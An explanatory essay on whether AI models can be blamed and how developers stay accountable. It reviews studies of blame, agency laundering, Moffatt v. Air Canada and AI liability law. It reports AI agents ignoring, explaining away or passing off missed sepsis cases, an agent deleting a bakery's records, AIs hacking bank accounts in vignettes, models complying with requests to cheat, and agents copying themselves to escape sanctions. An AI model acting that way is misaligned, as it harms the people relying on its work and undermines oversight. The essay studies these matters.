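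The single running copy is the most obvious thing to blame for the false tip, since it produced the tip and had access to the relevant reasons. Timfduffy leans towards this answer because copies share little or no memory. On this view, blaming one copy for what another did is a bit like blaming a person for the acts of their counterpart in a parallel universe. If the developer had kept the full record of the run, engineers could load it into the same model and continue the conversation, and the model might well apologise. But they could do this a thousand times, and it would be strange to say that there were then a thousand culprits, or that an apology from one settled the matter for the rest.

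The weights last longer, and changes to them affect later behaviour. But the same weights produce a vast number of harmless conversations, and they do nothing until someone runs them. Another candidate is the character the model plays, which developers try to keep fairly stable from one version to the next. If "persistence" reflects badly on anything, it is probably this character, so it may be the best target for a judgement of attributability. However, one set of weights can play many characters, and a developer can train new weights to play an existing character.

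One could also hold the whole system responsible, including the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Engineers can often prevent a repetition most easily by changing the system, for instance by stopping an agent from submitting forms without approval. However, different companies may control different parts of the system, and taking away a tool is a precaution that doesn't require blame.

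For those who justify blame by its effects, nothing in current AI models is quite the right target. The instance that can understand a complaint soon ends, and the weights persist but aren't updated by the complaint. Giving models lasting memory would help.

### Assigning duties to AI agents

There is better evidence that models respond to duties people give them in advance. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The study covered five models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

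In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost target.

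With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

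The researchers then tried several ways of organising the teams. In one, the manager made a programmer the safety lead, who had to ensure that the whole program met the safety goal and was allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation.

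| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead helped about as much on average as using a single agent, but the gain ranged from 79 points for Mythos Preview to none for Claude Opus 4.1. On the news task, the gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

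To see why the safety lead helped with sepsis, the researchers had another model read the agents' logs and record whether anyone had tested the program, found missed cases and tried to fix them. When they adjusted for these three behaviours, the lead's advantage fell from 26.4 points to 6.4. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they assigned only the set-ups, not the behaviours.

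These results support giving agents clear roles, but they are not evidence for blaming them. The safety lead was responsible in the way a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers. It received its instructions before the work began, and nobody criticised or sanctioned an agent for an earlier failure. Telling agents that they are responsible also isn't always enough. When the researchers told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem it saw, teams still did worse on the sepsis task than single agents.

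McGeer could reply that people learn to take their duties seriously partly because others blame them when they don't. That may be true of people, but here a change to the agents' instructions was enough. To test whether blame adds anything, researchers could give agents a lasting memory and let them fail at a task. They could then give some agents a neutral report of what went wrong, and the others the same report with blame added. If both groups improved equally on the next task, the blame would have added nothing.

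## How people divide blame between AI systems and humans

Danaher's worry that manufacturers could escape blame by making robots more humanoid assumes that people who blame a machine will blame its makers less. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people online to read a short story in which an AI system does harm and then judge who was at fault. Many people put some of the blame on the system. Whether they then blame the company less depends a good deal on whether the researchers make them divide a fixed amount of blame or let them blame everyone as much as they like.

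### Taking the AI off the list

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

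Of the 190 jurors who passed the reading checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. The researchers designed the last two cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. People therefore blamed the AI more often when they could also blame a company, which would be unexpected if they blamed the AI only because they had no one better to blame.

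Three of the jurors began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript but revised it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's entire share of the fault to the company. Juror B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportion to one another. Juror C blamed the company less than before, even though there was one fewer party to blame.

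Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 judgments, and in 71 of these (73%) some of its fault moved to the victim or the user when the AI was taken off the list. That 73% includes jurors like Juror B, who had not changed their minds about anyone. The victim or user took more than a proportionate share in only 26 of the 95 judgments where this could be calculated (27%). Even that figure may be too high, because some jurors would probably have given different numbers the second time even with the AI still on the list, and no comparison group tested this.

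The jurors saw the company's role differently. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% and pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

### Letting people blame everyone

Other researchers ask people to rate each party separately, so they can blame one more without blaming another less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used scales from 0 to 100 in five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45.

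A later study, with about 160 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite tests showing that it could attack banks. In the other, the AI chose to hack the accounts, and the developer had never run the tests. People blamed the AI more and the user less when the AI had made the choice, but their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the versions. The study therefore gives no sign that blaming the AI more led people to blame the developer less, even though the developer's conduct seems less bad in the second version, where it skipped the tests rather than ignoring their results.

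Participants blamed the user less when the story involved more parties. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 in an earlier study that described a single system, although the user behaved the same way in both. Adding the developer also lowered ratings of the user but hardly affected ratings of the AI. However, these comparisons are between studies with different participants, whose average age rose from about 38 to 45 or 46, which may explain part of the difference.

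Companies often describe their models as agents that understand, explain and create. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether such wording protects the companies from blame. In the study, 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure put several people in hospital and killed one. Half read that Dr. A.I. "made an error", and half read a version presenting it as the company's tool.

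The average ratings hardly differed. On a scale from 1 to 100, students gave the company 72 when the wording presented the chatbot as an agent and 69 when it presented it as a tool, a small difference in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted. They gave the chatbot 50 and 49. In a statistical model that also included the students' experience with AI, agent-like wording did lower the company's rating, and it raised the chatbot's rating among students with little experience. But the sample was small and the effect appeared only in this model, so it is weak evidence that a company can reduce its blame by describing its chatbot as an agent.

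People also tend to hold owners responsible for what their robots do. In one of three experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025), 179 Americans read about a robot that attacked a man who had entered its owner's yard. Those who read that he was an elderly neighbour with dementia blamed the owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Those who read that he was a criminal praised the robot more than the owner. The results for a pet were similar, but people blamed a security guard more than his employer. If people see an AI agent as property, they will probably give its owner much of the blame, but that could change if they come to see it as an employee.

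In the interviews and comments collected for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who thought an AI had behaved badly often also faulted the user, for example for giving unclear instructions, and some traced the problem to the programmer.

### Making the AI seem more human

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested Danaher's concern more closely by describing some AIs as if they had minds. The data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility. On average, they gave the AI 8%, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. Participants who saw the AI as having more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

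In the next two studies, Joo described the AI to some participants as a person. One description was of a tall thirty-year-old man with a dog, and another was of a fun-loving guitarist called Tony. In the second study, 163 people rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7. In the third, 101 people again divided 100% among the parties.

| | AI, human-like | AI, plain | Company, human-like AI | Company, plain AI |
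|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Shares of 100% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.5% |

The human-like description increased blame for the AI in both studies. The company got less blame when people divided a fixed total and slightly more when they gave separate ratings, but both differences could be due to chance. For the decrease, Joo got a *p*-value of 0.045 using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which most psychologists would not count as significant.

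It is also unclear how much people's general views of AI affect how they assign blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how much the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. The answers correlated at most weakly with how much fault the jurors gave the AI (0.12 and 0.11).

A robot's consciousness seems to affect blame more when the story says explicitly whether the robot is conscious. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will*, describe a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd about Sal, a robot that looks, talks and acts like a human and steals a wallet it finds. Participants tended to judge Sal free and blameworthy if they read that robots like Sal feel pain, have emotions and consciously deliberate, and tended not to if they read that the robots had no such experiences. The results were similar when Sal returned the wallet and participants were asked about praise.

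Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the connection depends on emotion and caring, which is close to Véliz's argument about moral zombies. But Shepherd's non-conscious Sal was also described as not consciously deliberating, so people may have excused it for lacking that kind of control rather than for lacking feelings.

### Machines and people in the same role

Many experiments compare a machine with a human who does the same thing. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, based theirs on real defendants in Florida whom a computer program had scored for their risk of reoffending. In one study, 200 people assessed an AI or a human who advised a judge on bail. In another, 194 people assessed an AI or a human who made the bail decision. Participants rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility from −3 to 3.

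People judged the AI and the human about equally responsible as causes, and blamed them about equally. They also agreed about as strongly that each should compensate those harmed, although the AI had no money. But they were more willing to say that the human had the authority, skills and duty to do the job. For both humans and AI, they agreed most strongly that the decision-maker or adviser should justify its decision or advice.

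Elsewhere the results conflict:

- **Less blame for machines.** Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed a robot somewhat less than a human or a company for the same decision in most versions of their story. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when its decision did harm than when it did not. In one of Carro and Lagnado's studies, a human who chose to hack bank accounts got 94 for blame, and an AI that did so got 74.
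- **More blame for machines.** In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed robots that gave moral advice more than humans who gave the same advice. The difference was moderate when the advice was to do nothing (an effect size of 0.56), but small and uncertain when it was to act (0.26).

Part of the conflict may come from what people expect of machines. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. People may find a machine's inaction harder to forgive if they expect it to calculate the best outcome. This expectation would not explain why they blamed machines and humans equally in the bail cases.

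Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found in 2023 that people divided responsibility between a driver and a warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they considered both kinds of system to be mere tools.

None of these comparisons shows whether people blame an AI's makers less when they blame the AI. People could blame an AI and a human judge equally for a bad bail decision, whether they blamed the software company heavily or not at all.

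### Excusing oneself

Someone who has used an AI to do something wrong has a reason to blame the AI that a bystander lacks. In the first of three studies in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode. They judged the owner slightly less harshly if they imagined being the owner themselves (−32.6, versus −36.0 for someone else, on a scale from −50 to 50). In that case, they also credited the car with slightly more awareness and agency.

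The second study had 587 participants and used Delphi, a real AI system that gave moral advice. In the story, someone who had $10 to share with a stranger kept $8. When Delphi had called this ethical, people rated themselves −11.6 and someone else −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves −18.2 and someone else −12.9.

Dong and Bocian conclude that people transfer responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. Their evidence is indirect, because they never asked how responsible the AI was. In the Tesla study they used the car's perceived agency as a stand-in for responsibility, and in the Delphi study they assumed that advice in favour of a choice made it easier to shift responsibility. Delphi's approval also made other people's selfishness look worse, which sharing the blame with Delphi would not explain. They also did not test whether a human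 adviser's approval would have been an equally good excuse.

### Cheating through a machine

A separate question is whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with real money. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

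In the first study, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a program. About 75% were honest when they specified what it should report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from. Honesty fell to about 15% when they only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The 15% may exaggerate the change a little, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, but the reported numbers showed the same pattern.

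Vague instructions seem to explain more of this than the machine does. When 390 other people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating by their own account, and they did not ask machines for it significantly more often than humans. What the two kinds of agent then did was very different. About half of the human agents refused a request to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply, whereas GPT-4 and the other models tested overwhelmingly complied. (All of these models are now old.)

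Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out what they want, because this lets them keep seeing themselves as honest. That explanation is plausible, but the dial experiments do not show whether people blamed the program or expected others to blame it.

### What the ratings measure

Much of the apparent shifting of blame could come from requiring the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose someone rates a company's blame at 60 out of 100 and its AI's blame at 20. The company's share is then 60/80, or 75%. The person then reads that the AI is called Tony and plays the guitar, and raises its blame to 40. The company's share falls to 60/100, or 60%, although the person's opinion of the company has not changed.

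Separate ratings avoid this problem, and people do not keep them to a fixed total. The students who read about Dr. A.I. gave the company, the chatbot and the patients average ratings that add up to about 163. This fits the point that blame is not a fixed quantity, as in the example of the shop manager who carelessly hires a thief. But courts that award damages have to divide a fixed sum, so a forced total is more realistic for them. Separate ratings also do not guarantee that people judge each party independently, since the user in the hacking story got less blame when there were more parties to consider.

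Scales that set two parties against each other are even harder to interpret. Washington and Friedman point out that a middle answer on such a scale could mean that both deserve a lot of blame or that neither deserves much, so they used separate ratings in their later experiments.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. A student who gave Dr. A.I. 50 for responsibility may have meant that it deserved blame or only that its advice caused the harm. People can distinguish the two when researchers ask about both. When a user ordered an AI to hack bank accounts, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors what legal fault means before asking about it, so their percentages are not simply moral judgments either.

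These ratings also may not predict well what happens after a real accident. Unlike real jurors, the mock jurors did not hear evidence or argue with each other. However, in a final round, a calculator showed them what their percentages would cost each party, and few changed their division enough to alter who had to pay. Whether customers keep using a product might not depend on whether they blame its maker. Regulators mostly act on what the law requires of companies.

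### Whether public opinion settles anything

Surveys of how people blame AI are at most evidence of what the ordinary concept of responsibility includes. They do not settle whether the blame is fitting. If responsibility depends on capacities such as control or reasons-responsiveness, a survey cannot show that a model has them. Survey evidence does matter to philosophers who appeal to common sense. Shepherd argues that they should either explain why consciousness matters to responsibility or justify ignoring a widespread belief that it does.

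Public opinion matters more if, as some read Strawson, being responsible is nothing more than being held responsible. The way people blame AI would then determine whether it is responsible. But people's answers change with the format of the question, so defenders of this view would have to say which way of blaming counts. It would be strange if a model became more responsible because a questionnaire required the shares of blame to add up to 100%.

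Smith and Vickers hold that an AI's responsibility depends partly on whether people are disposed to react to it with resentment or indignation, and partly on its actual capacities. The blame ratings are weak evidence even of that disposition, because Joo treats blame as a judgment rather than a feeling, and the participants who blamed the human-like AI more did not like or trust it any less.

People who justify blame by its effects, as Vargas and McGeer do, have the most practical use for these experiments, because they would have to count any shift of blame away from developers as a drawback of blaming models.

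## Whether holding models responsible would weaken developers' accountability

Blame ratings measure what onlookers think, but companies choose how to describe their models' mistakes, and courts and legislatures decide who pays for the harm. If these institutions all began to treat models as responsible, developers might more easily avoid both blame and paying damages. Whether they would depends on who would then have to pay, and who would have a reason to act differently next time.

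### Agency laundering

A company can use a machine to avoid responsibility without claiming that the machine is to blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this practice "agency laundering", after money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In one example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid a row, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows also want to abolish it. When the subject's supporters complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

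On their definition, someone launders her agency if:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing helps to cause what happens there.
3. She presents it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures her own part in causing what happened.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events for which she is responsible.

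The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A department head who believed her department should be run democratically might also set up a committee and correctly predict its decision. She would only have to explain why she set it up, and could do so truthfully.

In 2017 reporters from ProPublica found that they could buy Facebook advertisements aimed at users in the category "Jew hater". Facebook's system classed this audience as too small and suggested further categories. The company explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into their profiles, and its chief operating officer said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering, even if Facebook was merely careless. The explanation drew attention to the algorithm and away from the company's decision to sell advertising with so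 little human oversight.

They don't object to all software that influences people. Uber's app keeps drivers working by reminding them how close they are to an earnings target, but the company is open about this. They do object to how Uber handled "surge" pricing, in which fares rise at busy times. The app encouraged drivers to work by predicting high fares that did not always materialise. The chief executive also said that the market set the price, although Uber had built the system that set it.

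This did not require anyone to believe that Facebook's algorithm deserved blame, so refusing to hold AI responsible would not prevent laundering. But if people thought of models as responsible, the third step would be easier for companies, because a model with values and judgement sounds much more like a committee than an advertising algorithm does. The developer of the agent that deleted the bakery's records could say that the agent had made a poor decision, which might be true. This answer would be laundering if it kept the bakery from finding out that the developer had ignored its own staff's warning about shortcuts.

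### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published an objection the same year. They accept that the law can make almost anything a legal person, as it has with companies and rivers, because legal personality is only a set of rights and duties. But they worry that nobody could enforce a robot's duties, and that the people behind it would use it to avoid liability themselves.

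"Of, for, and by the People: The Legal Lacuna of Synthetic Persons" uses the example of the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to control the price of tin. The Council borrowed heavily in its own name and could not pay when the price collapsed in 1985. The English courts held that its creditors had contracts with the Council and not with the states, which left the creditors with nobody worth suing. A company could similarly give its riskiest work to an electronic person with very little money. Courts rarely look behind a company to make its owners pay, and if a robot worked without anyone's instructions, they might find nobody behind it to hold liable.

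One could require the robot's makers to put money into an account for it, but the money might run out. A court can imprison a person who can't pay, or at least make them apologize, but neither would mean much for a robot.

The worry that developers would become less accountable is a good objection to making AI systems legal persons, but a weaker one to holding them morally responsible. Someone could believe that the clean-up agent was to blame for deleting the folder and also that the developer should pay for the loss. The risk is that the moral belief would make people more willing to accept the legal change.

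### When it pays not to know

Developers might also test their models less if the models were held responsible for surprising behaviour. The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby have suggested roughly this division of responsibility. Under it, the developer of a self-driving taxi would be responsible if the taxi hit a pedestrian while following a rule the developer wrote for crossings, but the taxi would be responsible if it hit someone after choosing an unexpected option at an oddly painted crossing that nobody had planned for.

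Suppose a fault in an agent has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Extra tests would cost $6,000 and reduce the chance to 1%, preventing $10,000 of expected harm, so they are worth running. The developer would also learn about the remaining risk from the tests, so any later harm would no longer be unexpected. The table gives the developer's expected costs, including the tests, under three rules.

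| The developer pays for | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Half of all harm | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| All foreseen harm and half of unexpected harm | $10,000 | $16,000 |

A developer that pays for all the harm saves $4,000 by testing. If the model's share of responsibility halves what the developer pays, testing costs slightly more than it saves. Under the last rule, which is closest to Danks and Kirby's proposal, the developer loses $6,000 by testing, because what it learns makes it liable for more.

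Danks and Kirby were writing about moral responsibility, but a court could make the developer pay whether or not philosophers hold the taxi responsible. Negligence law also removes part of the problem, since a developer who skips a cheap and useful test is careless and can't excuse itself by saying the harm was unexpected. But this works only if a court can tell which tests the developer should have run.

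Surprise also becomes a weaker excuse once a problem is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and saw it spread much faster than he expected. It was debatable at the time whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse today. Similarly, a developer whose agent confuses a shortcut with a folder can plead surprise only the first time, though each new generation of models can produce new surprises.

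### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

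Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". (News reports often attribute these words to the airline.) He called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against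 another. The airline owed Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the amount Moffatt had overpaid for the flights, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

If the airline had won, Moffatt would have received nothing, because a chatbot has no money. The airline would also have had less reason to correct the chatbot.

The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a responsible agent. The airline applied the same argument to its human representatives, but employers are normally liable for what their employees do wrong at work. If a clerk had carelessly given Moffatt the same advice, the clerk might have deserved some blame, but the airline would still have owed the money.

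### Blame and money divide differently

Two parties can both be fully to blame, so blaming a model need not reduce the blame on its developer. Even if the clean-up agent recognised the shortcut and deleted the real folder anyway, a developer who had ignored a warning would be just as careless.

Another agent's responsibility can still be relevant as evidence of what was foreseeable. If an accountant steals from a client after thirty years of honest work, her employer can say that nobody could have foreseen it, partly because stealing was her own choice. Developers can rely on this excuse less, because they can test a model's decisions thousands of times before releasing it, which an employer can't do with an employee before hiring her.

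Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed sum that someone has to pay. Suppose the law let courts assign fault to AI, and a court put 40% of the fault for the bakery's $100,000 loss on the agent and 60% on the developer. If each party owed only its own share, the bakery would receive $60,000, because the agent has no money. Under joint and several liability, the bakery could collect the whole $100,000 from the developer. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, but for losses such as pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. So holding a model responsible could reduce what victims recover, but only where each party owes just its own share.

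### Companies as a model for AI

The law already holds companies responsible although they are not human, and many philosophers think companies can be morally responsible too. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems raise much the same questions. Firms pass the test for agency that he applies to machines, since economists explain what firms do by the firms' beliefs and goals. List (2019) adds in *Group Responsibility* that a group's responsibility does not reduce to its members' responsibility. Blaming the group can therefore fill a gap when the members' individual faults fall short of the harm they did together.

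List tentatively concludes that some AI systems could also bear responsibility and have limited legal personhood. But he thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency or someone has agreed to be liable for what they do.

An agreement of this kind settles who pays, and whoever signs it has a reason to demand a safe system. Requiring moral agency helps victims less, because a model that reasoned well about right and wrong would still have no money to compensate them. Its developer would have to work hard to meet the standard, but might have little reason to keep improving the model once a regulator had approved it.

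*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the requirement is too onerous, because moral machines are hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also doubts that agreements fill responsibility gaps unless there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This doubt seems right about blame, since an insurer that pays for fire damage is not to blame for the fire. The doubt matters less to a victim who mainly wants compensation.

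Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think the differences between companies and AI agents make corporate responsibility a poor guide to AI responsibility. For accountability, the most important difference is probably who a sanction affects. A fine costs a company's shareholders money, and they can replace the managers, who can change how the company works. A model has no shareholders or managers of its own. The people who can change it work for its developer, so a fine will improve the model only if it costs the developer money.

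### Shared duties

Some philosophers think humans and AI should share responsibility. Hyungrae Noh of Pusan National University defends a version of this view, summarised in EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*. Noh agrees that AI systems lack the understanding, experience and intentions that blame requires, and thinks people can't be to blame for harm they could not predict. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Noh argues instead that programmers, users and developers have a duty to monitor AI systems, modify them, and disconnect or delete them when necessary. Noh thinks a sufficiently autonomous system has the same duty to prevent harm.

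These duties concern future conduct, as a lifeguard's do, so giving some to a model takes none away from its developer. They could also improve the conduct of both, since models respond to duties people assign them in advance. But the proposal doesn't settle who would pay the bakery. It also starts from a premise that is too favorable to developers, because a developer that could not have predicted a particular deletion may well have known that a few hundred were likely each year.

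### Agents with their own money

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, deals with payment more directly. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI agent could be sued without having the right to vote. The hardest case it considers is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died, because there may be nobody to sue if the agent then does harm.

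Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage, because the owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. The paper suggests that courts could likewise seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. Agents would have to register before doing business and would have to hold capital or insurance. Companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve an agent that had lost its registration.

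The arrangement would pay victims as long as the money lasted. It could also change what developers do, because an insurer would presumably charge more to cover a badly tested agent. Sanctions would give the agent itself a reason to behave only if they could set back its lasting goals and it could not escape them by copying itself under a new name. The paper recognises this kind of escape as a serious problem.

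The effect on developers' accountability depends largely on whether the agent's fund sets a minimum or a maximum on what a victim can recover. The paper models the fund on the Roman *peculium*, which a slave used to do business on his owner's behalf and which capped the owner's liability at its value. If an agent with $50,000 did $300,000 of damage, the same cap would leave the victim $250,000 short, much as the Tin Council's creditors were left short. But the law could require the fund without the cap and make the developer or owner pay the rest.

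Arresting a ship works partly because the owner wants it back, so a court can put pressure on the owner by holding the ship. A court can't do this with an AI agent that has no owner, and for such agents some form of personhood may be the best option left. But if people could end their liability by abandoning an agent, they would have a reason to abandon the dangerous ones. Whoever released the agent should therefore remain liable for as long as a court can find them.

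### The law in December 2026

California has gone furthest in addressing the excuse directly. Its law AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried.

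Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would keep defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". (A defendant might argue that an AI agent is an "entity", but a court would probably reject this, since it would let the banned defence back in.)

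The law doesn't make a case easier to prove. If the bakery sued in California, it would still have to show that the developer or the accounting firm had been careless. The defendants could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but they could argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In the careful version of the case, that defence might well succeed. A developer that knew little about its model might try the same defence, so the law still leaves developers some benefit from not knowing.

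The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with this problem better. It treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer, who is liable for damage from defects without proof of carelessness. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

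The directive still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover the loss of data that people use for professional purposes. If an agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but the bakery would not. In many countries, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. This defence may appeal to AI developers.

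In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims such as the bakery therefore depend mainly on contracts and each country's negligence law.

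Electronic personhood has made no progress in Europe. In 2020 the European Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Some US state legislatures have ruled it out in advance. Idaho was the first state to bar AI from personhood by statute, in a law that also excludes animals, objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, and legislators in Ohio and Missouri have proposed bans.

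These state bans on AI personhood stop a company from shifting its liability onto an AI, but that was not always the main reason for them. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, and finds that states use genetics to decide who is a person, a test they took from laws that declare embryos to be people. The bans also don't require developers to pay for anything. AB 316 does more for accountability, although it takes no position on what AI is.

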